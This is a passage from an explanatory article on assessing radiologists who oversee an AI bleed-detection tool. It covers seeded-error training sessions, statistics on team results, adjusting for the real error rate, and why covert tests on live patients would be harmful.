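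One session therefore can't certify an individual as competent, but it can show that someone needs help, particularly if the debrief reveals a misunderstanding such as "no mark means no bleed". Article 26 will require overseers to be competent, so the hospital can assess them by combining the scenario with a quiz, their clinical qualifications and a review of their real cases.

Results from a whole team are more precise. If 20 radiologists each meet four seeded errors and together catch 60 of the 80, the interval narrows to about 64% to 84%. This calculation assumes the 80 answers are independent. If everyone saw the same four scans, one difficult scan could account for most of the misses, so the facilitator should use a larger set of scans. Team results can also show which kinds of error the team tends to miss. If nearly everyone catches the false marks but few find the small bleeds, the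 next session should focus on small bleeds.

The hospital also needs to adjust the results to the real error rate. Pesapane argues that clinician and model should be evaluated as a pair, and that medical education has almost no infrastructure for doing so. Suppose a team catches 75% of the wrong outputs in training and wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones. In a session where half of the outputs are wrong, the team is right in 82.5% of cases and the tool alone in 50%, so the team seems to add a great deal.

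In the emergency department from the earlier example, only 9.5% of outputs are wrong. If the team behaved the same way there, it would be right in 88.6% of cases, slightly below the 90.5% the tool achieves alone. To improve on the tool, the team would have to reject fewer correct outputs. A team can therefore look excellent in training and still make the results worse, although this calculation again treats all errors as equally serious.

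### Secret tests on the ward

A hospital should not hide the AI's mark on a real bleed to test whether the radiologist finds it, even though people behave differently when they know they are being watched. The patient's scan would lose its place in the queue, and if the radiologist missed the bleed, the hospital would have caused the harm it was trying to prevent.

Adding a fictitious patient's scan to the live list is less dangerous, but it still takes 12 minutes of the only radiologist's time while real patients wait. It also damages trust. Staff who know that some strange outputs are tests may assume a genuine fault is another test and not report it. Staff who expect punishment for failing have a reason to hide their mistakes, whereas the article on simulation lists discussing errors without punishment as one of simulation's uses.

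Practice cases can keep some of their surprise if staff agree in advance that the cases will sometimes appear on a separate training screen during quiet periods. The facilitator explains each case immediately afterwards, and should cancel the exercise if the department becomes busy, even though errors are most likely to go unnoticed on busy nights. Nabecker and colleagues recommend workplace simulation as an option for CPR training where resources are readily available.

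For those nights, the hospital can review bleeds the tool has already missed. The example tool misses about five a month in normal use, and the records show how long staff took to find each one.
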